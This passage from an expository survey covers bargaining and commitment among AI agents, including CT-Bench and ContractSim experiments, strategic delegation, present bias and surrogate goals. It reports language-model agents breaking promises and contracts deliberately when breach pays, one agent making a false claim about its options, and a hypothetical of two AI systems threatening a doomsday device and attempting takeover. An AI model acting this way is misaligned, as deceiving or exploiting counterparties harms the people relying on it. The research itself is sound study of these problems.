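- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can finish without two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, each player promises to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves, rather than exchanging chips directly. It can refuse when the time comes, and a player that no longer needs help has a reason to do so, since every chip it keeps is worth 5 points.

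Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, almost always pairing each with a copy of itself. They told the agents to be selfish and to cooperate only if doing so would strictly benefit them. Each agent also saw both players' best routes and the chips those routes required, so it knew how the other would fare without a deal unless it misread the board.

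Before the first move, the agents have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract. In a *programmatic trading* contract, they specify for each square which player will supply a chip to the other. A separate language model, the judge, turns the terms into structured data, both players confirm them, and the game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that cannot supply a chip it promised scores zero. In a *natural-language trading* contract, the agents negotiate the same kinds of terms, but instead of summarising them, the judge rereads the conversation at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move. In a *programmatic points* contract, each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

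The table gives averages over the six models:

| Contract | Normalised joint reward | Both players finish | Both beat their no-deal outcomes on asymmetric boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Programmatic trading | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Programmatic points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |

Only the programmatic trading contracts raised the average joint reward appreciably, and nearly all of the gain came from the two Qwen models and GPT-4.1. The scores of the other three models hardly changed. Qwen-3-30B, which had broken 94 percent of its promises without a contract, improved most, from 0.52 to 0.82. But broken promises don't fully explain who gained, since Llama Scout broke about half of its promises and did no better with a contract.

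In another version of the game, the players swapped chips immediately, so neither had to trust the other to pay later. The joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with programmatic trading. A contract added about a quarter as much as it did when players could break their promises, which suggests that most of its benefit came from securing future payments.

Wyse and colleagues played each board only once per model and contract type, except for GPT-4.1, which had five runs. Those repeats did not change the ranking of the contracts. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones were available when the study appeared in July 2026.

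### When wording gets in the way

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract and 79 percent with programmatic trading, but only 46 percent with natural-language trading. The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors do not explain the lower rate. The two kinds of contract were also about equally generous, covering an average of 1.3 squares per player.

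Each player needed help with two squares on these boards, so the average contract was not quite enough, and the players had to make further promises during the game. Under natural-language contracts they proposed fewer than half as many, 1.4 per game against 3.0. Agents that declined such a promise cited their existing contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under programmatic trading. They apparently treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete.

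When two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a contract on a mutually dependent board, Blue falsely claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route. Red accepted the claim and offered an extra green chip to keep Blue interested. Blue may have misread the board rather than lied. Either way, a mistake about what would happen without a deal changed the terms, even though the agents had the information to correct it.

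### Who gains from a CT-Bench contract

On asymmetric boards, programmatic trading raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change Red's. This is surprising because Red has the better fallback and should be able to ask for a large part of the surplus.

Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue gets nothing unless Red pays for one of Blue's moves. If Red does this and gets nothing in return, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. If each pays for one of the other's moves, both get 70, so Blue takes the entire surplus and Red is no better off than without a deal. Red gains only if Blue pays for at least two of Red's moves. With two, Red gets 75 points and Blue 65. If the players could transfer points freely, the Nash solution would give Red 105 points and Blue 35.

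On these boards, 49 percent of programmatic trading contracts gave both players the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may not have noticed better opportunities, because Red would have to find a new route across squares that Blue could pay for. The models may also have treated an equal exchange as the default, as many of the students in Jena did, although here exchanging equal numbers of squares divided the gains very unequally.

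The agents bargained harder over points. In 39 percent of the points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one player was to receive anything from the other. On one such board, Red asked for all 20 of the points that Blue could offer, Blue countered with 5, and they settled on 18, with nothing in return. Ultimatums were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for Red on these boards. GPT-4.1 also negotiated more for itself as Red when it could see Blue's position, and therefore how much Blue needed a deal. It averaged 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when the positions were hidden.

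Points contracts still did little to raise the joint reward. They give Red a stake in Blue's success but don't oblige it to pay for any particular move, so Red can break its promises as before.

### Mixed pairs of models

Playing against a copy hides what happens when one agent keeps its promises and the other does not. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the 20 mutually dependent boards. The table gives average scores, with the player that moved first listed first:

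| Pair | No contract | Programmatic trading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B as first mover let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, finished, and then stopped cooperating. It kept 6 of its 102 promises. An enforceable contract protected GPT-4.1 from this and also raised Qwen's score by almost 14 points. Even an agent that exploits others can benefit from a contract that stops it, because its partner can then safely help it more.

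Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own and scored higher. A contract removed GPT-4.1's advantage, but Haiku gained nothing and the pair's total fell by 10 points or more. So when agents already cooperate fairly well, a contract can lower their total score, perhaps because they specify some squares badly and then can't adjust.

### Agreements that should not have been made

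In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a longer and less predictable contract, which nobody enforced. Their test suite, ContractSim, separates three tasks that CT-Bench mostly combines: reaching an agreement, writing terms that serve both agents, and keeping to those terms. The study first appeared in August 2026 and used newer models than CT-Bench did (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol).

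One agent plays a customer with $200 to spend on catering, and the other plays the caterer. They can exchange up to 50 rounds of messages about prices, deliveries and payments. The contract then runs for 11 weeks. Payments and deliveries alternate, starting and ending with a payment. Only the caterer knows what its ingredients cost and how many have spoiled. In the most uncertain of the six environments, an ingredient's price can triple from one delivery to the next, and as little as half of an order may arrive.

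The agents almost always reached an agreement. Every combination of the three language models negotiated three times in each environment, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. Agreement was also common in CT-Bench, where the agents accepted a contract 86 percent of the time.

However, in about 15 percent of negotiations, the agents signed a contract outside the bargaining range, meaning that its terms did not benefit both sides even assuming both kept to them. These failures were concentrated in environments with high uncertainty. In one such environment, where the customer also valued the food less, only three of the nine pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine did.

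Models had more trouble judging what they could promise as caterers than as customers. Depending on the model, 69 to 89 percent of caterer proposals were feasible, compared with at least 96 percent of customer proposals. Only 77 percent of the final contracts met Sajja and colleagues' reliability standard, which requires a 95 percent chance that the parties can carry out the contract. Agents in both roles often accepted offers worse than ones they had already passed over.

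Clauses for unexpected events could have helped. Such a clause might let a caterer short of tomatoes deliver two portions of pasta instead of a pizza, or make up the shortfall the following week. Sajja and colleagues calculated that contracts with these clauses could give both sides more at the same reliability, but the agents rarely included them unless the prompt suggested it. When the prompt did, the agents added the clauses, but the contracts became hardly any more reliable.

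### A simple rule for conceding

Sajja and colleagues compared the models with a much simpler negotiator, which starts with a high target and lowers it towards its no-deal outcome as the deadline approaches. It accepts the other side's last offer if that offer meets the current target. Otherwise, it makes small changes to the offer until the result meets the target.

Applied to the 100 hours of machine time, the rule sets A's target after t of T rounds at

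20 + 60(1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

if A opens by asking for 80 hours. With β = 1, the target falls steadily and reaches 50 halfway through. If both agents use this setting, they meet at an equal split. With β = 0.5, A concedes more slowly at first and still wants 65 hours at the halfway point. Against a B that concedes steadily, A then gets about 57 hours. Neither agent's utility function changes at any point.

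This rule reached mutually beneficial contracts even in highly uncertain environments, where the language models often did not. It also tended to outperform them under less uncertainty, but by a smaller margin. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many fallback values and plotted the best contracts that met the reliability standard, whereas they plotted an average of three contracts for each pair of models. The results still show that the caterer's private information did not make good agreements impossible, since a rule that cannot use language found deals that the models missed.

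### Breach when breach pays

Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep contracts by writing 180 and having each model carry them out with a programmed partner. Supplying the contracts separates an agent's conduct from its skill in negotiation. One kind of partner kept its side until the model broke the contract, then stopped cooperating.

All three models broke contracts with this partner, in 16 to 90 percent of games depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the deliveries, when the caterer could no longer respond by stopping them. On average, this earned it about $366, compared with $344 for a program that followed the contract.

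As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 percent. In one game, Opus 5 kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. The program that complied made $49. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $5 more than that, while Gemini earned $8 less, so Gemini's breaches were not simply profitable opportunism.

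The models broke their contracts about as often when the chance of being able to comply was 95 percent as when it was 55 percent, which suggests that difficult terms don't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classified 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 percent of caterers'. That difference is plausible, since a customer only has to pay, while a caterer may run out of an ingredient such as tomatoes.

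Powell described the same problem, with military power in place of money. Once the last delivery has arrived, the customer has no reason to pay for it. The programmed caterer trusted the customer anyway. A caterer that anticipated the breach would demand payment in advance, but then the customer would have to trust the caterer. If neither is willing to go first, they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

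The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner never performed, they nearly always withheld their own performance too, although Opus 5 as a caterer spent about $20 on average before it gave up.

Players in CT-Bench cannot breach a trading contract in this way once they have signed it, because the game moves the chips automatically. Promises made without a contract are a closer comparison, and the models broke 32 percent of those on average. That figure counts promises while the ContractSim figure counts whole games, but the newer models in ContractSim clearly still broke agreements when they gained by it.

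Automatic enforcement would be harder for the catering contract than for the board game. Anyone can see which square a player has entered, but if the caterer delivers too little, the customer cannot tell whether the ingredients spoiled or the caterer decided not to buy any. A rule like the one in CT-Bench, under which a player that can't supply a promised chip scores zero, would punish the caterer equally in both cases. Wyse and colleagues also expect precise contracts to work less well where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

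Sajja and colleagues changed the prompts instead. In the main experiment, they had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff, so the breaches show how the models pursue that goal and may not show how they would act under a different instruction. When the prompt forbade the agents to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent, and their payoffs fell too. With both additions, most customers earned about as much as the program that complied, while caterers earned substantially less.

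Telling an agent about future dealings gives it a selfish reason to comply, while forbidding breach restricts what it may do even when breaking the contract would benefit it. But a partner that can't see the prompt can't check for either addition, and the agent's owner can gain by leaving the prohibition out. Sajja and colleagues therefore conclude that reliable compliance will probably require institutions that penalize breach.

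## Negotiators chosen for their preferences

An agent's own preferences can have the same effect as a penalty for going back on its word. If B would rather have no deal than a small share, it will refuse the small share without any contract or penalty, so A has to offer more to get a deal.

Suppose A makes a single final offer to divide the 100 hours of machine time. A purely self-interested B accepts 20 hours, which is what it would get without a deal, and A keeps 80. Now suppose B's owner sends a delegate that prefers no deal to any share under 60 hours, and A knows this. A offers 60, because the 40 hours it keeps are still twice what it would get without a deal. B's owner gains 40 hours, although nothing but its own preferences stops the delegate from accepting less. Schelling's union officials, by contrast, were unable to settle for less even if they wanted to.

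A's owner can't win those hours back by sending a delegate of the same kind. Two delegates that each insist on 60 hours need 120 in total, so both owners end up with 20. In theory, an owner who makes the final offer gains nothing from a tough delegate. A gets 80 hours anyway if B is self-interested. If B is tough, a tough delegate leaves A with 20 hours instead of 40.

### Shaping a delegate through its contract

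An owner can give a human delegate such preferences through pay. A negotiator who earns a fee for securing at least 60 hours, and nothing otherwise, has no reason to accept 59. With a software delegate, the developer can set the objective directly.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) studies games in which both sides know the delegates' contracts. It shows that the right contracts can make any efficient outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat they would not carry out.

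The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of program equilibrium shows roughly how this can work. Suppose each owner pays its delegate more for mutual cooperation than for defecting against a cooperator. Each delegate then wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, and both owners can get 3 instead of 1. An owner who sends a self-interested delegate gets only 1, because the other delegate sees this delegate's contract, expects defection and defects too. With these simple contracts, two delegates might still defect out of mistrust, so making cooperation the only equilibrium takes more careful contract design. Like the folk theorem for conditional commitments, the result covers every efficient outcome and so doesn't determine which one the owners will aim for.

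Fershtman and colleagues illustrated their result with two competing producers. In such a market, an owner can pay its manager a bonus for sales as well as profits. The manager then produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and a rival that sees the contract should produce less to keep prices up. If both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less.

*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports that laboratory participants acting as owners rarely chose the sales bonus. They were right not to, because managers with unequal contracts did not behave as the theory predicts. An aggressive delegate helps its owner only if the other side gives way.

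### Which preferences spread

Preferences can also become common without anyone choosing them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this, called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors with the same preferences they leave. In the machine-time example, the material payoff is hours, so a taste for refusing small shares spreads if agents that have it average more hours than those that don't, even after counting the deals they lose by refusing.

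Imagine a large population in which soft agents refuse any offer below 40 hours and tough agents refuse any offer below 60. They meet in random pairs, see each other's preferences, and toss a coin to decide who makes the final offer. Two soft agents average 50 hours each, because the one making the offer keeps 60 and the other gets 40. When a soft agent meets a tough one, the soft agent gets 40 hours and the tough one 60, whoever makes the offer. Two tough agents get 20 each.

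These payoffs are the same as those for the two AI systems that could each lock in a demand for 60 hours, so the share of tough agents again settles at one third. Every meeting between two tough agents still ends in an impasse.

A newcomer could take over this population if its preferences made it insist on 60 hours against everyone else but accept an equal split with its own kind. It would do as well as a tough agent against the existing agents, and it would get 50 hours instead of 20 when it met another newcomer. Newcomers would therefore replace the existing agents, and impasses would disappear. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used a similar argument in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) to show that only efficient outcomes can be stable when agents see each other's preferences.

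If agents cannot see each other's preferences, newcomers can't recognise their own kind, and whoever makes the offer has to offer tough and soft agents the same terms. Tough agents also lose every deal that would give them less than 60 hours, so they do worse than soft ones, however many of them there are. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that agents who cared only about material payoffs would have no reason to depart from it.

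Toughness can benefit a negotiator even if the other side only sometimes recognises it. Suppose A recognises a tough B with probability r and offers it 60 hours, but otherwise offers 40. A tough B refuses 40 hours and gets 20 instead, so it averages 60r + 20(1 − r) hours, which is more than 40 only if r is above one half. But if A's usual offer is 20 hours, B loses nothing by refusing it, and even a slight chance of recognition makes toughness worthwhile.

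A also needs evidence of the delegate's toughness that is hard to fake. An announcement proves little, as with B's claim to have a second machine, unless A can check it, for example by inspecting the delegate's contract or program.

In these examples, a tough agent knows how much the other side can concede. Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev removed that advantage in *The Evolutionary Role of Toughness in Bargaining* (2004), where bargainers have private information about what a deal is worth to them. A tougher bargainer gets better terms but loses more deals. Heifetz and Segev found that moderate toughness can survive if the other side can recognise it.

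To see why moderation can be best, suppose B makes the final offer and B's no-deal outcome is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60 hours. B can see A's minimum and meets it whenever that leaves B with at least its no-deal outcome.

| A's minimum | Chance of a deal | A's average hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 75% | 42.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 40 |
| 70 | 25% | 32.5 |

A minimum of 50 hours gives A the most, even though it blocks a quarter of the deals. Without a special preference for toughness, A would accept 20 hours, and B would offer exactly that.

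### Delegates in the laboratory

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegation in the ultimatum game by adding a third participant who acted for either the proposer or the responder. In some treatments proposers had to use a delegate, and in others they could choose whether to use one.

Proposers got a larger share when they used delegates, whether or not delegation was their choice. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer in this game already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggests two other reasons. Responders may find a harsh offer easier to accept when it comes from a third party, and they may be reluctant to refuse it because that would also punish the delegate. A proposer can exploit this reluctance by paying its delegate to make tough offers. Neither reason would apply to a responder that cared only about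 its own payoff.

According to Chlaß and Miettinen, responders also gained from delegates whose incentives were visible to the other side, as the theory of tough delegates predicts. But when proposers could not observe the delegation, responders ended up with less than they would have without a delegate, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. The experiment did not test what happens when both sides commit at once, so it does not show how often two tough delegates would fail to agree.

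Other rules for hiring delegates can reverse the proposer's advantage. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had proposers hire agents from a competitive market to make their offers. Offers were significantly higher when proposers had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to the responders' power to reject offers and to the way proposers paid their agents.

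Fershtman's 2007 experiment gives further reason to doubt that delegates automatically adopt the interests of the people they represent. Economics students at Tel Aviv University played a trust game in which a sender could pass any of 100 points to a receiver. The experimenter tripled the points passed, and either the receiver or an agent on a fixed fee decided how many to return. Receivers deciding for themselves returned 25 percent on average, while agents with a neutral title returned 56 percent. Agents introduced as the receiver's representative were no more loyal to the receiver than those introduced as the sender's.

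Ten pairs played without an agent and 15 groups played with a neutral one. These samples are small, but the difference in points returned was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The agents lost nothing by being generous with someone else's points, because their own fee did not depend on the result. A flat fee is therefore a poor choice for an owner who wants a tough negotiator.

### Preferences that shift over time

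A tough delegate helps its owner only if the delegate will still want the same thing when the offer arrives. Bargainers with *present bias*, who give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, may not. Given a choice between $1 in a year and $2 in a year and a day, people routinely wait for the $2, but they take $1 today over $2 tomorrow. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) examines what this does to negotiations. It uses a standard model in which an agent at time t maximises

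U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

where u_t is the payoff in period t, δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of waiting, and β is a number below 1 that captures present bias. When every payoff lies in the future, β applies to all of them and makes no difference to the agent's choice. Once one of them is immediate, it counts 1/β times as much as before relative to the rest. With β = 0.5, an immediate gain or cost counts double. The examples below set δ to 1 to isolate this effect.

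Present bias can make a threat worthless. Suppose B resolves on Monday to refuse any offer below 60 hours, and on Friday A offers 30. By refusing, B would lose 10 hours immediately but gain a reputation for firmness worth 15 hours later. On Monday, both amounts were in the future and the gain outweighed the loss. On Friday, B, with β = 0.5, counts the later 15 hours as 7.5 and accepts. If A knows about the bias, it can ignore the threat from the start. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* likewise concludes that the commitments of present-biased bargainers are less credible, all else being equal.

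A negotiator's present bias can hurt the other side. In one of the paper's examples, A proposes how to divide a surplus of 1,000. B has to spend effort worth 100 now to evaluate the offer, and its reward comes later. A assumes that B has no present bias and offers 100, expecting B to break even and accept. But B has a β of 0.8, so it needs a later reward of at least 100/0.8 = 125 and refuses. B loses nothing by its long-term preferences, since the reward would only have made up for its effort, but A loses the 900 it would have kept.

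If A knows about the bias, it can offer 125 and keep 875. B's bias then forces A to make a better offer, as the delegate's toughness does. Some earlier studies concluded that bargainers gain this kind of advantage when they are unaware of their own bias.

That advantage disappears if A can change the timing of the payment. A can pay B the 100 immediately, so that B gives full weight to both the cost and the reward, and still keep 900. A could also make the contract easier to read, or lend B money without interest to cover its initial costs. The paper calls such arrangements *cross-commitments*, because one side uses them to keep the other to its plan. Paying immediately is cheaper, since B values 100 now as much as 125 later.

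A can also use the timing of payments to exploit B. In another of the paper's examples, B has a β of 0.5, an immediate bargaining cost of 50 and an alternative that will pay 75 later. In advance, B plans to refuse anything below 125, which would leave it 75 after costs. A offers 87.50, paid immediately. B now counts both the payment and the cost double, so the deal seems worth 175 − 100 = 75, as much as the alternative, and B accepts. B nets only 37.50, half of what the alternative would have paid, and A keeps the other 37.50.

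Being aware of one's own bias does not always help. Suppose a bargainer can act in any of four periods, adds 15 to the value of an immediate payoff, and loses 10 for each period by which it misses the best time. The paper works out what an aware bargainer would do. The same reasoning gives the result for an unaware bargainer, which always believes that it will stick to its plan from the next period on.

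| Situation | Best period | Aware bargainer | Unaware bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost, later reward | 1 | Acts in period 2, loses 10 | Acts in period 4, loses 30 |
| Immediate reward, later cost | 4 | Acts in period 1, loses 30 | Acts in period 3, loses 10 |

When the reward is immediate, an aware bargainer knows it would give in during period 3. Waiting in period 2 would therefore delay giving in by only one period, so it would give in during period 2 as well, and by the same reasoning it gives in at once. An unaware bargainer waits two periods because it wrongly expects to hold out until the end.

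Two bargainers who are unaware of their own present bias may never agree if they take turns making offers and the proposer bears an immediate cost. Each proposer asks for extra to cover a cost that now seems large. The other refuses, expecting to get its usual share by making the next offer, but then asks for extra itself when its turn comes. The paper models this outcome but does not test whether it occurs. Fearon and Powell explained failed bargains without assuming that bargainers misjudge themselves in this way. Private information can also cause delay, so repeated delays are weak evidence for present bias.

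Bargainers who know they have a present bias can bind themselves before the talks begin, as the Philippine savers did with their locked accounts. The paper suggests making this commitment with a third party if the other side might exploit knowledge of the bias. An owner could also send a delegate without the bias. If the commitment holds, the bargainer behaves as though it had no present bias, and the usual bargaining models apply again.

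### When it pays to be accommodating

An agent facing an opponent that won't give way does best if it is willing to accept a small share. It gets 40 hours from a delegate that insists on 60, whereas a second tough delegate would get 20. In the population of soft and tough agents, the soft ones therefore did better once more than a third of the others were tough. Softness also helps when nobody can see it, because it doesn't worsen the offers an agent receives and keeps the agent from refusing useful ones.

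If the other side can see this willingness and makes the final offer, it will offer less. The loss can be larger if the agent cares about the other side. Suppose B values each of A's hours half as much as one of its own. Without a deal, B's utility is 20 + 10 = 30, while a deal that gives A all 100 hours is worth 50 to B. If A knows this, it can offer B nothing, and B will accept. B gains by its own utility function, but if B is a delegate whose owner cares only about the hours B gets, the owner loses the 20 hours it would have had without a deal.

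A preference for keeping promises is a safer way to be accommodating. In the two-week example based on Powell's work, A ended up with 40 hours because B could not trust A's promise about the second week. If B could have seen that A preferred to keep its word, they could have made the deal that gave A 70 hours. This preference would not make A more willing to accept a small share, so it would give B no reason to offer A less.

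## Agents given a surrogate goal

An owner can choose an agent's preferences to win better terms, as with the tough delegates above, or to make a failed negotiation less harmful.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. His rival Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, she may carry out the threat, which wastes her money and hurts Bob's business. Bob therefore gives his agent a *surrogate goal*, which makes it care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing her from spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

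According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### When the agent yields and when it refuses

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $200, and the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business. Suppose also that the agent gives in to 60 percent of such threats, and that Alice always carries out a threat that fails.

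| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent yields** | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $300 | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $300 |
| **The agent refuses** | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $500 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing |
| **Average** | Alice gains $80, Bob loses $380 | Alice gains $80, Bob loses $180 |

The surrogate goal makes no difference when the agent yields. When it refuses, Alice still loses her $100, but Bob no longer suffers the harm. Alice's threats work as often and cost her as much as before, so she has no reason to object.

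Instead of giving his agent a surrogate goal, Bob could bind it to refuse all threats, but Alice would then gain nothing by making them, so she would have a reason to resist the change. He could also pay her not to threaten him, but he would first have to estimate how much her threats are worth to her. A surrogate goal requires no such estimate because it leaves Alice's bargaining position unchanged.

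The method only works against threats, meaning harm that Alice would have no interest in causing except to pressure Bob. If the advertisements would also win her new customers, burning money would be a poor substitute for them.

### Why Alice has to believe it

Once Alice has switched to threatening to burn money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, because he loses $300 if the agent yields and nothing if it refuses. But if Alice suspects that the agent only pretends to care about her money, she will go back to threatening to advertise. To make the surrogate goal credible, Bob therefore needs a way to show Alice that his agent will respond to both threats alike.

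Even if Alice believes this, she has no reason to prefer the new threat, since both bring her $80 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. But if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal and threatens to advertise anyway, the agent will refuse more often than Bob would have wanted.

DiGiovanni describes another solution, in which the agent responds to a cheaper surrogate threat as it would to a more expensive ordinary one. If the agent treats a threat to burn $80 like a threat to spend $100 on advertising, Alice averages 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 80 = $88 from the new threat, $8 more than from the old one, so she prefers it. The difference also compensates her for a small risk that the goal is fake. If an agent with a fake goal always refuses, so that she burns $80, she does better with the new threat only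 if she puts the chance of a fake below about 5 percent. With a bigger discount, she would prefer the new threat even if she thought a fake was more likely, but threatening Bob would also become more attractive.

### The Demand Game

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, the kind of change in bargaining that leaves no agent worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define this for players who send delegates to play a game for them. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play game G, and let u give the original players' own payoffs. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

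u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player with certainty. An improvement on average would not be enough.

Their example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army. A country that arms and holds back does better than an unarmed one whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore arm, which leaves the following choices (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

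| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If both sent only their leaders to demand it, without armies, there would be no war and each country would get a payoff of 1. The other three payoffs would be the same as in the table.

The parliaments can therefore forbid their commissions to arm, and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −5 to each country. They could, for instance, pay the commissioners according to the table above. The unarmed game then looks the same to the commissions as the armed one, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise, the result is the same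 as before.

Suppose each commission demands the desert with probability one sixth, which makes the other indifferent between demanding and holding back. War then breaks out one time in 36, and each country averages about 0.83. Under the new instructions, each averages 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds to prefer the new instructions, which are at least as good in every case. This matters because a parliament appoints a commission when it can't work out for itself how the game will go.

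Each parliament must make its instructions depend on the other's. If only Aliceland disarmed, Bobbesia could invade and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the parliaments can use a program equilibrium, in which each commission plays the unarmed game if the other has matching instructions, and otherwise arms and demands the desert. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, the players instead make promises about their behaviour that others can check afterwards. Such promises may be easier to arrange than programs that can read each other, but they deter a breach only if it can still be punished when it is discovered.

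The argument depends on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they must never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and removing such options must not change how they play. Second, they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The first assumption could fail if the commissions can make further commitments of their own. The second could fail if the names influence people. A commission might demand the desert more readily when it knows that no soldiers are involved, even if its pay depends on treating the clash as a war.

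A safe Pareto improvement is easy to find in simple games like this one. For games in general, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists under their assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem becomes much easier if the players can replace any bad outcome with a lottery over better ones. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to help a principal decide which of several games a group of agents should play when nobody can predict how they will play any of them.

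Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument for these improvements, and DiGiovanni discusses it. The new instructions are certain to do at least as well as the original ones, but a third set might do better. For example, Aliceland could send a commission that always demands the desert. If Bobbesia's commission saw this and held back, Aliceland would get 2, which is more than it averages in the unarmed game. One way to close the gap is to look for a change that improves on any instructions the players might choose, including aggressive ones.

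### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct such a change with *renegotiation programs*. Each agent first chooses the program it would have used anyway, called its default, and then wraps it in a program that works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other agent has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
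2. If so, it works out what would happen if both agents followed their defaults.
3. If both agents could do better than that, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If the two programs name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

In *simulated conflict*, the agents make the same demands as before, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that, instead of going to war over a territory, could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have. Unlike the parties in Powell's version of this lottery, the agents have programs that bind them to accept the result.

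DiGiovanni's 2026 example shows that the improvement may be modest. Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both propose that each try to take over without using a doomsday device. They still end up in conflict, but it is less destructive.

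DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, but notes important differences. People can evidently sometimes replace a destructive fight with a less destructive one, though this depended on the losing army keeping its word.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

An agent that has less to fear from conflict may demand more. In a variant of Fearon's example, two players must split $100 and have even chances in a fight, which would cost A $40 and B $10. A fight is then worth $10 to A and $40 to B, and the Nash solution gives A $35 and B $65. If a simulated fight replaces the real one, neither side pays any costs, and failing to agree is worth $50 to each. A can now refuse any offer below $50. B would get $15 less than before, so it will not agree to the simulation if it expects A to bargain this way.

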